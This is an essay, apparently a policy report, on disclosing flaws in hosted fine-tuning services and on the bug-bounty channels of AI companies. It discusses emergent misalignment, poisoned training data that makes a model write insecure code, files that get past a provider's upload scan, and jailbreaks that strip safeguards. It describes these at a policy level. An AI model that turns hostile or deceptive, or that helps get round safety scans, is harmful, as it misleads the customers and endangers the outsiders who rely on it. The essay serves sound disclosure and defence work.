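The objection is weakest when someone deliberately removes safeguards with openly harmful data, because the remedy is fairly obvious. It is strongest when ordinary-looking data accidentally causes misalignment. Poisoned training data falls in between, because a provider can easily block one known file but would find it harder to recognise every variation of it.

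### Arguments for the security label

One argument for calling the finding a security vulnerability is that the provider controls training and serving. This is most persuasive when a customer deliberately removes safeguards, because the customer is then the attacker and will not help. In accidental misalignment, the customer can clean its data or withdraw the model, but only after it learns of the problem, which the provider is much better placed to detect. The same is broadly true of poisoned training data, although a site that hosts the poisoned file can also take it down. The provider has less control where the customer can export the finished weights, as Google allows for open-weight models.

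This argument shows that the provider should hear about the problem, but not that the problem is a security vulnerability, because a provider has just as much control over a model whose only flaw is poor arithmetic.

Harm to outsiders is the other main argument for calling the finding a security vulnerability, but such harm only makes a flaw more serious. Faulty brakes and contaminated food also harm people, and nobody calls those security vulnerabilities. The outsiders here do have a stronger claim to protection than a customer who accepts a risk only to itself. People who use a business's chatbot did not choose its training data, and most cannot know that anyone tuned it. People harmed after someone removes a model's safeguards may never have heard of the service.

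Security differs from other kinds of safety because it involves an opponent who can learn from a warning. CERT/CC describes coordinated disclosure as a process for reducing adversaries' advantage while a vulnerability is being mitigated. Without an adversary, the usual reason for an embargo disappears. Accidental misalignment is therefore better described as a behavioural flaw, even when its effects are worse than those of many security vulnerabilities. A finder may still want to tell the provider first, for instance to check the result or to give the provider time to warn customers.

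Poisoned training data involves an adversary, so it deserves the security label if the finder has evidence of a workable attack. Deliberate safeguard removal deserves it if the report identifies a specific gap that the provider can close. The case for the label is weaker for a general demonstration that fine-tuning weakens safeguards, because Henderson and colleagues published one in 2024 and attackers may learn little from another.

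### Where software categories fit

CERT/CC's experience shows that some AI problems need no new category. The Software Engineering Institute set up an AI Security Incident Response Team in 2023. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Share Lessons from the World's First AI Security Incident Response Team* covers the team's early work, which included memory leaks in graphics processors, the chips that run most large models. Such a leak can let one program read data that another has left behind. Although that data might come from a chatbot, the leak is still a conventional vulnerability because the flaw is in a particular component, it breaches confidentiality, and the manufacturer can correct it.

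Flaws in the code around a model usually count as security vulnerabilities too. LangChain, a toolkit for building applications on language models, had a flaw that let attackers run their own code through a crafted prompt, and the flaw received a CVE number. In a fine-tuning service, a bug that let one customer read another's training file would also count.

The categories work less well when the weakness lies in what a model has learned. Cattell and colleagues compare two early examples. Proofpoint's email filter revealed enough about its scores for an attacker to copy the model and practise against the copy. This weakness received a CVE number. In 2019 the security company Skylight Cyber found how to get malware past Cylance's detector, which also relied on machine learning. CERT/CC published a note about that weakness, but it received no CVE number. Both weaknesses let an attacker learn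 to evade a filter, and it is hard to see why the CVE definition would cover only one of them.

CERT/CC says AI systems are difficult to handle partly because their workings are opaque even to their developers, so an analyst may see little besides inputs and outputs. It also notes that companies build products on other suppliers' models, which they may be unable to examine or update. Amazon would face this problem if tuning caused a flaw in Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku. CERT/CC adds that in discussions with the AI community it is not always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability would mean. A software bug is fixed when the program no longer does what it shouldn't. If a provider lowered a misalignment rate from 20% to 2%, the model would be better, but the finder and the provider might disagree about whether the flaw was fixed.

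Even so, CERT/CC has not restricted itself to problems that fit the definition of a vulnerability. Since July 2026, FLARE-AI users have been able to send their reports to VINCE, CERT/CC's platform for coordinating disclosure. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU researchers help close a critical security gap across AI platforms*, experts from CERT/CC and the AI response team review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected companies. A finder can therefore ask for help before deciding whether the finding is a vulnerability. FLARE-AI may suit accidental misalignment less well than its broad definition suggests, since Longpre and colleagues leave flaws that spread through fine-tuning to future work.

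### Who decides

The provider's view usually prevails now. Adam Gleave leads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for many of the leading developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he reports that developers listen to such findings but dispute their severity and set their own timetable for changes. Providers have an interest in the decision because they are expected to respond promptly to anything they accept as a security vulnerability.

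Cattell and colleagues propose letting a finder appeal to an independent panel. The provider could show the panel confidential data, for example to argue that the finder's questions were unrepresentative, and the panel could rule without making the data public. This would suit disputes over misalignment rates, because those rates depend heavily on which questions are asked. But the process has had little use. AI Village's *Coordinated Flaws Enumeration* described it as untested when the group was about to try parts of it at its second Generative Red Team event.

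Without such a panel, a finder does better to describe the case than to insist on a label, because a provider can easily dispute the word "vulnerability" but will find it harder to dismiss a training file that passed the provider's own checks and the model trained on it. The finder should state who would be harmed and which policy the behaviour breaches. If the finder believes that an attacker could exploit the flaw, the report should also list each step the attacker would take and identify which steps the finder has tested.

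## Weighing attacker uplift against openness

After describing the flaw, the finder must decide when to publish it and in how much detail. Publication can give attacker uplift, meaning it makes people who want to do harm more able to do it. But if the finder stays silent, customers go on using a flawed service and few people outside the provider can work on the problem. The balance depends mostly on how useful the details are to an attacker, how soon the provider can fix the flaw, and how much accidental harm happens in the meantime.

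### The case for publishing early

Customers have the most to gain from early publication. A business that tuned a model on its own code has no obvious reason to test the model's advice about money or marriage. If the business learns that such training can make that advice worse, it can test the model and withdraw it, even if the provider has done nothing.

Publication also lets people outside the provider build defences. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* (Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues, 2026) compares five changes to training that a provider could make to prevent emergent misalignment. The researchers used the insecure code that Betley and colleagues had published, along with legal, medical and security datasets from another group. Their best method mixes safe examples into the customer's data, chosen by comparing an ordinary model with models the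 researchers had misaligned on purpose. To build this defence, they therefore needed harmful training data, which a private report to OpenAI would not have given them.

Providers may also act faster when the public is watching. Supporters of full disclosure made this argument about software companies in the 1990s, and Gleave and his co-author Rich Barton-Cooper make a similar one about jailbreaks. They object that confidentiality agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's bounty programmes hide the extent of the risk and how quickly the companies respond. Such agreements also leave it unclear whether a finder may tell a second company whose models have the same weakness. Open publication reaches every provider at once, which is useful if several fine-tuning services share a flaw.

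Openness also protects against mistaken findings. When Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the insecure-code experiment on GPT-4o, they measured a much lower misalignment rate than Betley and colleagues did. If they had used different training data, they could not have told whether the data or something else caused the gap. Customers who see only a headline rate, without the data or controls, have to take it on trust.

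### The case for delay

A working recipe removes most of the cost of an attack and most of the skill it requires. Without one, an attacker who wants to remove a hosted model's safeguards has to find training data that gets past the provider's scan and produces a model that passes the later tests. Each failed attempt costs money and may lead the provider to suspend the account. An attacker with the finder's file can avoid these failures. The training itself can be very cheap, as it was for Henderson and colleagues.

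The attackers who gain most from publication are skilled enough to apply a discovery but not to make it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, call this range of skill a "Goldilocks zone". The zone is wider when the published material takes little skill to use. A ready-made training file for a hosted service takes very little, because the provider supplies the computers and the training software.

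Studies of software flaws support this concern. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared attacks after full disclosure with attacks after limited disclosure. Full disclosure raised the risk of a first attack, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the possible targets.

Patches can also help attackers. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, used decoy computers to count attacks exploiting any of 328 software vulnerabilities. They estimated that publication added between 0.11 and 0.74 attacks per machine per day, depending on the method of analysis. Once they allowed for the passage of time, a patch for an already public flaw reduced attacks, but a patch for a secret flaw caused a temporary spike. Attackers had probably learned of the flaw from the patch and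 struck before users installed it. The estimates are rough because only 44 of the 328 vulnerabilities attracted any attacks. The study also didn't measure the damage attacks caused.

A hosted service should be less prone to that spike, because the provider applies a fix for every customer at once. Models that attackers tuned before the fix are a harder problem. The provider can switch them off if it can recognise them, but that is difficult when the training data looked ordinary, and a mistake would cut off an innocent customer. The provider also cannot recall weights that a customer has exported. A few days of exposure could therefore cause harm long after the fix.

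Delay is also easier to reverse than release, because nobody can withdraw a file that people have downloaded. The provider may use the time to work on a fix. Gleave and Barton-Cooper say that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, and that some defences need only a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. That is less reassuring for fine-tuning, where the training data may look harmless.

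### Whether AI research favours attack or defence

AI researchers have often borrowed arguments for openness from software security. In 2019 OpenAI at first withheld the larger versions of GPT-2, a text-generating model, because it feared misuse. Researchers who published similar models replied that malicious people could easily build such models themselves and that defenders needed to study the threat. Shevlane and Dafoe object that this reasoning depends on facts about software that may not hold for AI.

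Programmers can often patch a software flaw within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw themselves, so secrecy achieves less. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast software flaws with a flaw in locks. In 2003 a computer security researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system, building by building, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible.

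Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research does security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and that this happens more often than with publishing software flaws. Their main reason is that AI misuse often exploits ordinary social habits. In one case, criminals imitated a chief executive over the phone with artificial speech, and nobody can patch people's tendency to trust a familiar voice.

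That reason applies only partly to hosted fine-tuning. The provider can change its scans, training and tests for all customers at once, so a fix is as easy to spread as it is for a website. But when the training data looks ordinary, the provider may not know what change would work, which makes the flaw more like the master-key problem than a software bug.

Shevlane and Dafoe also reject the common excuse that publishing is fine because another group will soon publish the same thing. They think researchers should ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. This seems right, because if every finder used the excuse, nobody would hold anything back. Discovery by attackers, however, is a legitimate reason to publish sooner, because researchers cannot prevent it by withholding their findings.

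The framework mainly concerns deliberate misuse, but an appendix extends it to accidents, with careless users in place of attackers. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers who build a text generator prone to offensive output could delay publication until they have solved the problem. This is sensible for a product that nobody uses yet, but customers already use hosted fine-tuning, so an embargo would keep them from hearing about an accidental flaw without protecting them from it.

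### An illustrative harm model

A simple model shows how these considerations trade off. Its numbers are purely illustrative and its units of harm are arbitrary.

Count days from the private report to the provider. Publication happens on day T and the fix on day F. Attackers cause harm at a daily rate of a before publication and b after it. Accidents cause harm at a daily rate of c while customers are unwarned. The model assumes that the fix ends all harm and that warned customers avoid all accidents. Total harm is then:

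H = (a + c) × min(T, F) + b × max(0, F − T)

The first part covers the days until publication or the fix, whichever comes first. The second covers any days between publication and a later fix.

| Situation | a | b | c | T | F | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers can use the flaw; immediate publication | 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 1,200 |
| Same flaw; 60-day embargo | 1 | 20 | 0 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
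| Same flaw; immediate publication speeds up the fix | 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | 20 | 400 |
| Same flaw; immediate publication, no fix within a year | 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 | None | 7,300 |
| Same flaw; 90-day embargo, no fix within a year | 1 | 20 | 0 | 90 | None | 5,590 |
| Accidental flaw; immediate publication | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 60 | 0 |
| Accidental flaw; 60-day embargo | 0 | 0 | 10 | 60 | 60 | 600 |

If attackers can use the flaw and a fix takes 60 days, the embargo is far better. Immediate publication leads to 20 × 60 = 1,200 units of harm, compared with 1 × 60 = 60 under the embargo. Publication might make the provider work faster, but even a fix on day 20 leaves a total of 400. Publication would do less harm than the embargo only if it led to a fix before day 3, when the total would reach 60.

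An embargo helps much less if no fix is coming. Over a year, a 90-day embargo reduces the total from 7,300 to 90 + (20 × 275) = 5,590, a reduction of about 23%. On these numbers, a longer embargo would always reduce the total further, and the best policy would be never to publish. This is a weakness of the model, which treats a as constant. Over a long embargo, attackers become more likely to find the flaw themselves, and a provider with no deadline has less reason to look for a fix.

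For an accidental flaw, the harm comes from the embargo. If a and b are zero and c, the daily accidental harm, is 10, immediate publication leads to no harm and a 60-day embargo leads to 600 units. In reality, some customers would miss or ignore the warning. If half the accidental harm continued after publication, the total over the same 60 days would be 300, half the total under the embargo. The provider could reduce c during an embargo by privately warning the customers most at risk, which would make a short delay easier to defend.

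If publication does not affect the date of the fix, delaying publication reduces harm only if b is greater than a + c. The finder will not know these rates, but can usually judge which is likely to be largest. Broad misalignment is of little direct use to criminals, so b may be small, but a training file that strips the safeguards from a capable model could make b very large.

### How likely others are to find the flaw

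An embargo protects people only while attackers do not know of the flaw. Suppose that, in the 60-day example, there is a 1% chance each day that attackers find it independently, after which they cause as much harm as if the finder had published. On average they would know of the flaw for about 15 of the 60 days, and the expected harm under the embargo would rise from 60 to about 350. With a 5% daily chance, it would be about 860. Both figures are below the 1,200 for immediate publication with a fix on day 60. But if publication would bring the fix forward to day 20, the expected harm from publishing would fall to 400. The choice would then be close at a 1% daily chance of rediscovery, and publishing would be better at 5%.

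AI tools have made rediscovery much more common in software. In a comment that Willison (2026) reposted, Willy Tarreau, who works on Linux kernel security, said that reports to the kernel's security list had risen from two or three a week about two years earlier to between five and ten a day. Every day, the list now received duplicate reports of bugs from different people, which he said had never happened before. In The Register's *Dirty Frag, Copy Fail, Fragnesia*, Christopher Robinson, a security specialist who works with open-source projects, estimated that about 30% of reported Linux security bugs were duplicates.

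When honest researchers submit duplicate reports of a bug, it is likely, though not proven, that criminals have found it too. A contributor to a mailing list run by Openwall (2026) called parallel discovery the biggest risk to embargoes, because an AI model that can find a bug for a defender can also find it for an attacker. Another contributor worried that companies train their models on users' prompts, so a researcher who discusses a secret flaw with a chatbot might help the next user find it. A finder should be careful about pasting an unpublished training file into a chatbot, particularly if the operator may train on users' prompts.

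Linux developers have changed their practice in response. The Linux kernel documentation page *Security bugs* has long told people to report bugs privately unless they are already public or trivial to discover, for instance with a widely available scanning tool. Newer guidance says to treat bugs found with AI as public because several researchers often find them on the same day, according to Slashdot's *Linux Kernel Outlines What Qualifies As A Security Bug, Responsible AI Use*. Linux creator Linus Torvalds called such bugs "pretty much by definition not secret" in a message quoted by Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports have made the Linux security mailing...*.

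Rediscovering a flaw probably takes longer in a hosted fine-tuning service than in Linux. Anyone can read the Linux source code and search it with an AI tool, but testing an idea about fine-tuning requires an account and a paid training run, and the provider can see every job. The speed of rediscovery also depends on how the finder found the flaw. If they ran the public insecure-code dataset on a newly available Gemini model, another researcher could easily do the same next week, and a long embargo would achieve little. If they designed a new dataset that evades the provider's scan, others are less likely to find it. A finder whose AI agent found the flaw in an afternoon from published papers should assume that somebody else's agent can too.

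### Open-weight models and the capability of the hosted model

An attacker who wants a model without safeguards can tune an open-weight model on their own computer, where no provider scans the data or monitors the traffic. A recipe for removing safeguards through a hosted service is valuable to them only to the extent that the hosted model is more capable or cheaper to use. If an open-weight model can be used to do the same harm, publishing the recipe barely helps attackers, so an embargo achieves little.

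The finder can test how much a flaw would add to what attackers can already do by giving the same harmful tasks to the tuned hosted model and to a strong open-weight model with its safeguards removed. The result may well favour openness, because hosted services do not always offer their newest or strongest models for tuning, as with the old Claude 3 Haiku on Amazon's Bedrock. But a hosted model might be much better at one dangerous task, so comparing general ability isn't enough.

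In a poisoning attack, the attacker wants to corrupt a particular business's model, and cannot do that by tuning their own copy of an open-weight model. They can still use an open-weight model to practise. Kaczér and colleagues note that other researchers have produced emergent misalignment in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, which take little compute to run. Success on a small model would not guarantee success on the target, since Betley and colleagues found the effect most reliable in large models such as GPT-4o.

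A finder who reproduces a flaw on an open-weight model can publish that version and withhold the settings and training file that worked on the hosted service. Researchers could then study the flaw without the provider's cooperation. Attackers would probably try the published version on the hosted service, so the finder should check whether it works there before publishing.

If the flaw is in an open-weight model itself, there is less reason for an embargo. The developer can correct the next version, but it cannot change copies that people have already downloaded, and it may not know who has them. Companies that host the model can still add their own checks, so notifying them privately a short time before publication may be useful.

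A more capable model can do more harm, and Shevlane and Dafoe point out that greater potential harm magnifies the effect of disclosure, whether good or bad. If a and b both double and c is zero, the better choice stays the same, but the wrong choice does twice as much harm. If there is also accidental harm, greater capability can change which choice is better. With a fix on day 60 and rates of a = 1, b = 5 and c = 10, immediate publication causes 300 units of harm and a 60-day embargo causes 660. If the model becomes ten times as useful to attackers, so that a = 10 and b = 50, publication causes 3,000 units and the embargo only 1,200. The finder should therefore reconsider the decision for each new model, even if the flaw is the same.

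### Grades of release

A finder can disclose part of what they know instead of staying silent or publishing everything. Shevlane and Dafoe list several things that AI researchers can release separately, including basic results, detailed results, code, datasets and trained models. For a fine-tuning flaw, there are four practical levels of disclosure.

| Grade | What the finder publishes | What attackers still lack | What defenders still lack |
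|---|---|---|---|
| Result only | The service and model, the misalignment rate and the kind of harm | The type of training data, the settings and the file | A way to reproduce the result or test a defence against it |
| Method without data | Also the type and amount of data, the settings and the controls | A file that they know works | The exact data, so a failed replication is hard to interpret |
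| Data on request | The method, with the file available to people the finder has vetted | The file, unless somebody leaks it or deceives the finder | Quick access, and any access for people the finder turns away |
| Everything | The training file, code, settings and all the answers | Nothing the finder has | Nothing the finder has |

**Result only** disclosure warns customers but also gives attackers a hint. In *Information Hazards*, Bostrom (2011) distinguishes a data hazard, where specific details create the risk, from an idea hazard, where a general idea is enough. Showing that something is possible can encourage others to attempt it. It has been public for some time that narrow training can misalign a model, so announcing another instance gives attackers little help. Announcing that a particular service fails to detect such training helps them more, because it suggests where to look.

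A result is also more useful to customers if the finder publishes the test questions and scoring rules with it. A business can then test its own tuned model without knowing which file caused the original problem. An attacker might use the same questions to check whether a poisoned model would escape notice, but they would help the attacker much less than the poisoned file would.

**Publishing the method without the data** holds back beginners but not capable attackers. A description such as "6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code and no warning" is nearly enough to rebuild the dataset using another model. Withholding GPT-2 did not stop two master's students from replicating it, and they published their version to show that a malicious group could do the same. Withholding the data is more effective if success depends on details that are hard to guess, such as the wording that gets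 a file past the scan. It also hinders defenders more in that case, because they would need those details to improve the scan.

**Data on request** keeps the file from casual attackers and lets other researchers check the work. The team behind Grover, a model built to generate fake news so that researchers could study the threat, published their code and for several months shared the larger model's weights with researchers who emailed them. Similarly, under the new Linux guidance, someone who publicly reports an AI-found bug should say that they have a reproducer (a way to trigger the bug) but send it privately if the maintainers ask. It is difficult to decide whom to trust, because an independent researcher without a university address may have a good reason to ask, and a finder working alone has little means of checking.

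Releasing **everything** is best for science and usually right after a fix. It is also reasonable from the start if the data is already public or would give attackers negligible uplift. Before releasing a file that the original provider now blocks, the finder should consider whether it would still work on another company's service.

Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, in which drawing attention to a known idea increases the risk. A dramatic announcement can do this at any grade. Conspicuous secrecy can too, because an adversary who sees people trying to hide something may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after the British government tried to ban it. A finder who withholds a dataset would do better to say so in a sentence than to advertise how dangerous it is.

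Disclosure at a lower grade can do less harm than either an embargo or full publication. Suppose a flaw is fixed on day 60, and until then attackers do 1 unit of harm a day under an embargo (a) or 20 after full publication (b), while unwarned customers do 5 a day by accident (c). Full publication on day 0 then does 1,200 units of harm, and a 60-day embargo does 360. If publishing only the result raises attacker harm to 3 a day and the warning prevents half of the accidental harm, the total is 5.5 a day, or 330 over 60 days. If the warning prevented all of the accidental harm, the total would be 180. The advantage depends on how many customers act on the warning, which is another reason to include test questions.

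The finder can also move from one grade to the next as the risk changes. Gleave and Barton-Cooper propose something similar for jailbreaks. After a fix or a set period, researchers could describe their work at a high level but would still withhold the full prompts and harmful outputs. In fine-tuning, the training file is the closest equivalent of the prompt. For accidental misalignment, the finder could publish the result and test questions almost immediately, and withhold the file only if an attacker could plant the same data in someone else's training set.

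## Choosing a reporting channel and checking its terms

A finder who decides to tell the provider before publishing should read a reporting channel's terms before using it, because some programmes require a confidentiality agreement under which the finder can no longer choose when or how much to publish. None of the main bounty programmes clearly invites reports of broad misalignment after fine-tuning, though OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty might accept one. Otherwise, the usual route is an unpaid contact address for reporting problems with a model, which comes with few commitments to the finder and few obligations.

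### How many AI companies accept reports

The survey by Piao and colleagues gives the best overall picture. They compiled a list of 264 companies from product lists in nine AI categories published by Gartner, a market research company. They then looked for each company's disclosure policy on its website, on bounty platforms such as HackerOne and Bugcrowd, and in the standard file where many websites explain how to report flaws, and found 168 policies. Two of the researchers separately classified a sample of 100 passages about AI and agreed closely. The team also traced changes to the policies up to August 2025.

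They found no reporting channel at 96 of the companies (36%). Another 40% ran a bug bounty, 16% took reports under a published policy without paying, and the remaining 8% gave little more than a contact address. Only 48 companies (18%) mentioned AI flaws at all. Among companies that make models, about half mentioned AI flaws and only 8% had no channel. Data science and machine-learning platforms did worst, with no channel at 68%. Some smaller companies that tune open-weight models probably belong to that group, and a finder there may have only customer support to write to.

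The figures on scope come from far fewer policies. Companies accepted reports of jailbreaks in three of 11 mentions and of harmful output in ten of 22. Most of the 264 companies never mention harmful output, so the second figure doesn't show that nearly half of AI companies accept reports of it. That category also includes insecure output, which can be an ordinary software flaw, such as a program that runs whatever text a model produces. Piao and colleagues put the share of companies that accept reports of discrimination, toxicity or misinformation at 5%.

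Eight companies excluded some AI reports for showing too little impact, and seven excluded some because they expected a model to behave that way. A finder can use controls to answer the claim that the behaviour was expected. If a coding assistant turns hostile but a model tuned on secure code does not, the provider can hardly say it expected the hostility. Showing impact is harder, because most finders have evidence of what a model says but not of any harm it has caused.

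### OpenAI's three programmes

OpenAI's Security Bug Bounty pays for conventional flaws. It rewarded 409 of them between April 2023 and March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. OpenAI has since raised the rewards, and a critical flaw in a core product can now earn a base reward of up to $30,000. An exceptional one can earn $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). The core products include the API Platform, through which customers use fine-tuning, so a bug that exposed one customer's training file to another would probably qualify.

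A tuned model's bad answers would not qualify for OpenAI's bug bounty. An earlier version of the rules, from when the top reward was $20,000, excluded problems with the content of a model's replies unless they also had a security impact that OpenAI could verify directly. OpenAI explained that such problems are not discrete bugs and often take substantial research to solve. It asked people to report them through a separate form for model behaviour, and said that in very limited cases it might reward academic papers on model safety. Anyone with such a paper should check whether the current rules still include that offer.

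On 25 March 2026 OpenAI (2026) launched its Safety Bug Bounty for risks that do not meet the test for a security vulnerability. Its three listed categories cover agents (AI products that take actions for a user), leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and ways around account restrictions. None covers fine-tuning flaws, and jailbreaks are out of scope. The top reward is $7,500, according to Quinn, a journalist at the technology news site Digit.

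OpenAI may reward flaws outside the listed categories case by case if they create "direct paths to user harm" and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps". This clause comes closest to covering fine-tuning, but the announcement does not mention fine-tuning, so it is unclear how OpenAI would apply the clause.

Poisoned training data fits the clause best because the finder can show that a particular file passes the upload scan and makes a customer's model write insecure code, and can suggest blocking such files. Accidental misalignment fits less well because the harm is less direct, although the finder could propose a discrete step, such as adding a check for deception to OpenAI's tests of tuned models. Deliberate safeguard removal fits worst because OpenAI may regard it as another jailbreak and the people harmed are often not users.

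The reproducibility standard could also cause trouble. OpenAI requires attacks that hijack someone's agent through hidden instructions to work at least half the time. It sets no such threshold for other flaws, but a 20% misalignment rate may look low by comparison. The finder should explain that the result to reproduce is the effect of training, and state in how many runs the tuned model did worse than its control.

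OpenAI's third programme, the Bio Bounty, is private, and applicants must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). OpenAI (2026) made it permanent in July and doubled the reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biosafety test. From 28 July the programme covered only GPT-5.6, and OpenAI said it would tell participants about later changes. A finding that a model is broadly misaligned does not qualify if the model still refuses requests about biological weapons.

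### Anthropic's programmes

Anthropic is relevant to finders of fine-tuning flaws mainly because customers can fine-tune its Claude 3 Haiku model on Amazon Bedrock. Its public bug bounty rules, dated May 2026, cover infrastructure and code. Jailbreaks, harmful content and other problems with model responses are out of scope, but Anthropic gives an email address for reporting them and asks for enough detail to replicate the issue. A finder could report broad misalignment in a fine-tuned Claude model to that address, though Anthropic doesn't promise payment. Anthropic's responsible disclosure policy, last updated in February 2025, lists a different address for the same purpose. The address in the bounty rules is the safer choice because it is more recent, and the finder can also copy in the older one.

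Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* is much narrower than its name suggests. It pays up to $35,000 for a universal jailbreak that extracts detailed answers to a set of harmful biological questions. Anthropic shares these questions only with accepted participants, who must sign an NDA. People outside the programme can use a public form described in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting*, but this form is also for universal jailbreaks related to biological threats.

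Anthropic has also opened a HackerOne channel for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with cyberattacks. It announced the channel and a draft severity scale after the US government had interrupted access to the model. According to Gleave and Barton-Cooper, anyone can submit a jailbreak without an NDA, report it to other companies, and publish it once they have agreed the timing with Anthropic. The channel pays nothing and would not cover a finding about a tuned Claude 3 Haiku.

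These terms are close to what someone who finds a flaw in a fine-tuning service would want, and Anthropic offers them for findings that are arguably more dangerous than most cases of broad misalignment. A provider would therefore find it hard to argue that misalignment reports need stricter secrecy.

| Channel | Scope | Pay | Confidentiality | Right to publish | Broad misalignment after fine-tuning |
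|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Security Bug Bounty | Conventional security flaws | Up to $172,000 with bonuses | Until OpenAI authorises release; earlier rules aimed for 90 days | Yes, with agreed timing | Refused |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Agents, proprietary information, account integrity; other flaws case by case | Up to $7,500 | Not stated in the launch announcement | Not stated in the launch announcement | Unclear |
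| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biology | $50,000 | NDA | Only with OpenAI's consent | Refused |
| Anthropic bug bounty | Infrastructure and code | Varies | Until Anthropic confirms in writing | Yes, with agreed timing | Refused |
| Anthropic model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks on biology | Up to $35,000 | NDA, even after a fix | Only with Anthropic's consent | Refused |
| Anthropic cyber jailbreak channel | Cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 | None | No NDA | Yes, with agreed timing | Refused |
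| Anthropic's address for model issues | Safety issues, jailbreaks and similar concerns | None promised | No separate terms | No separate terms | Accepted for Anthropic's models |

"Refused" means the finding falls outside the published scope. A company can still make an exception, and one finder received a bounty for a fine-tuning finding in 2025.

### Google, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceXAI

Google's position matters most for new work because it is expanding its fine-tuning service. According to Gleave and Barton-Cooper, its vulnerability programmes exclude jailbreaks and problems with model content, so Google would probably refuse a report of broad misalignment. It might accept a report of poisoned training data that showed an attack on another customer. Piao and colleagues classed Google among the nine companies most supportive of AI reports, partly because it has a separate channel for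 reporting abuse of its products, but that support is mostly for problems with an identifiable attacker.

Google says it excludes content problems because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts", and it prefers people to report them through the product. Gleave and Barton-Cooper dispute that reason for jailbreaks, but it is stronger for accidental misalignment, where harmless-looking data may leave no obvious pattern to block. A slow fix is only a reason not to pay for each report as if it were a bug. Google could still acknowledge reports and collect them for its researchers.

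Gleave and Barton-Cooper tried the product's own reporting tools. One was a thumbs-down button with labels such as "Offensive/Unsafe". It sent no acknowledgement and offered no way to track the report. The other was a form for reporting unlawful content, with a warning that Google might take no action. Neither had room to describe a method. These tools would suit a fine-tuning finding even less, because the evidence is in a training file and hundreds of scored answers, and people usually reach a tuned model through an endpoint rather than a chat window. A paying Google Cloud customer might do better to open a support case, which should at least produce a written record.

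Microsoft is harder to classify because it is unclear how it would respond to a report of broad misalignment. It made more AI-related changes to its policy than any other company in Piao and colleagues' sample, mostly about rewards, and it published a severity table for flaws in AI systems. One category in the table covers inputs that reliably make a model produce highly unexpected output, but this describes an attack on a finished model rather than a change in behaviour caused by training. Anyone who finds a flaw in an OpenAI model tuned on Microsoft's service should report it to both companies.

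Meta would probably refuse a report of an alignment flaw. Gleave and Barton-Cooper say it excludes model content, and Piao and colleagues quote Meta as rejecting some AI reports that "cannot consistently be reproduced". A customer who tunes Meta's Llama models on Amazon's service has more reason to contact Amazon first, because Amazon ran the training and can withdraw the tuned model.

SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, also excludes model issues from its bounty and directs them to a safety email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper used this address to report a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on a chemical weapon. The only reply was automatic. This is a single case from more than a year ago, but a finder who writes there should be prepared to get no reply from a person.

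### Services that tune open-weight models

A finding about a tuned open-weight model may concern the company that released the weights, the service that tuned them, or both. Google's exclusion of model content applies to both Gemini and Gemma. If a customer can export the weights, the report should say so.

Amazon would probably refuse a report about harmful answers alone. Piao and colleagues quote Amazon as saying that some such reports are "about responsible AI usage" and have no clear impact on security. A report about poisoned data has a better chance if it traces the attack from the planted file to a customer's application. Amazon's policy, like some others, mostly listed eligible products and flaws without explaining them, so a finder may have to ask where fine-tuning belongs.

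For poisoned data, the site that hosts the file may act fastest. Hugging Face, a widely used site for sharing models and datasets, told researchers that its list of flaw categories was not exhaustive and that it watched for new threats. It might accept a report about a harmful dataset, but its published categories don't make this clear. Reporting only to Hugging Face would not help customers who had already downloaded the file.

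Piao and colleagues recommend that companies building on another company's model either forward reports to that company or tell researchers where to send them. Until they do, the finder has to work out which company supplied which part. Anthropic asks for separate reports to each affected organisation, and says it will never try to restrict reports to other companies about similar flaws in their services. Someone who finds a flaw in a fine-tuned Claude 3 Haiku should therefore report it to Amazon and Anthropic separately, and tell each that the other has the report. If no company offers a usable channel, the finder can still report to CERT/CC through FLARE-AI.

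These judgements can quickly become outdated. Piao and colleagues counted 205 AI-related changes to the policies of 46 companies between 2018 and August 2025. Most of their evidence on Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Hugging Face comes from that period.

### Criticism of secrecy and private grading

Gleave and Barton-Cooper accept that a company needs some confidentiality while it fixes a dangerous jailbreak, but they object that the NDAs continue long after the fix. Anthropic's covers "even resolved" flaws, and OpenAI's covers all prompts, model replies, findings and communications. Participants in Anthropic's programme may freely disclose only that it exists and that they took part.

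The companies have a reason to keep some details secret after a fix, because a prompt that no longer works on one model might still work on another, and the biological test questions are sensitive in themselves. But this doesn't explain why a participant needs permission to say that a flaw existed and how long the company took to fix it. Gleave and Barton-Cooper would limit the NDA to full prompts and harmful outputs once the embargo ends, and would let researchers tell governments and other affected companies. This seems a fair compromise for jailbreaks, but it may be too strict for accidental misalignment, because customers need to be warned before the fix.

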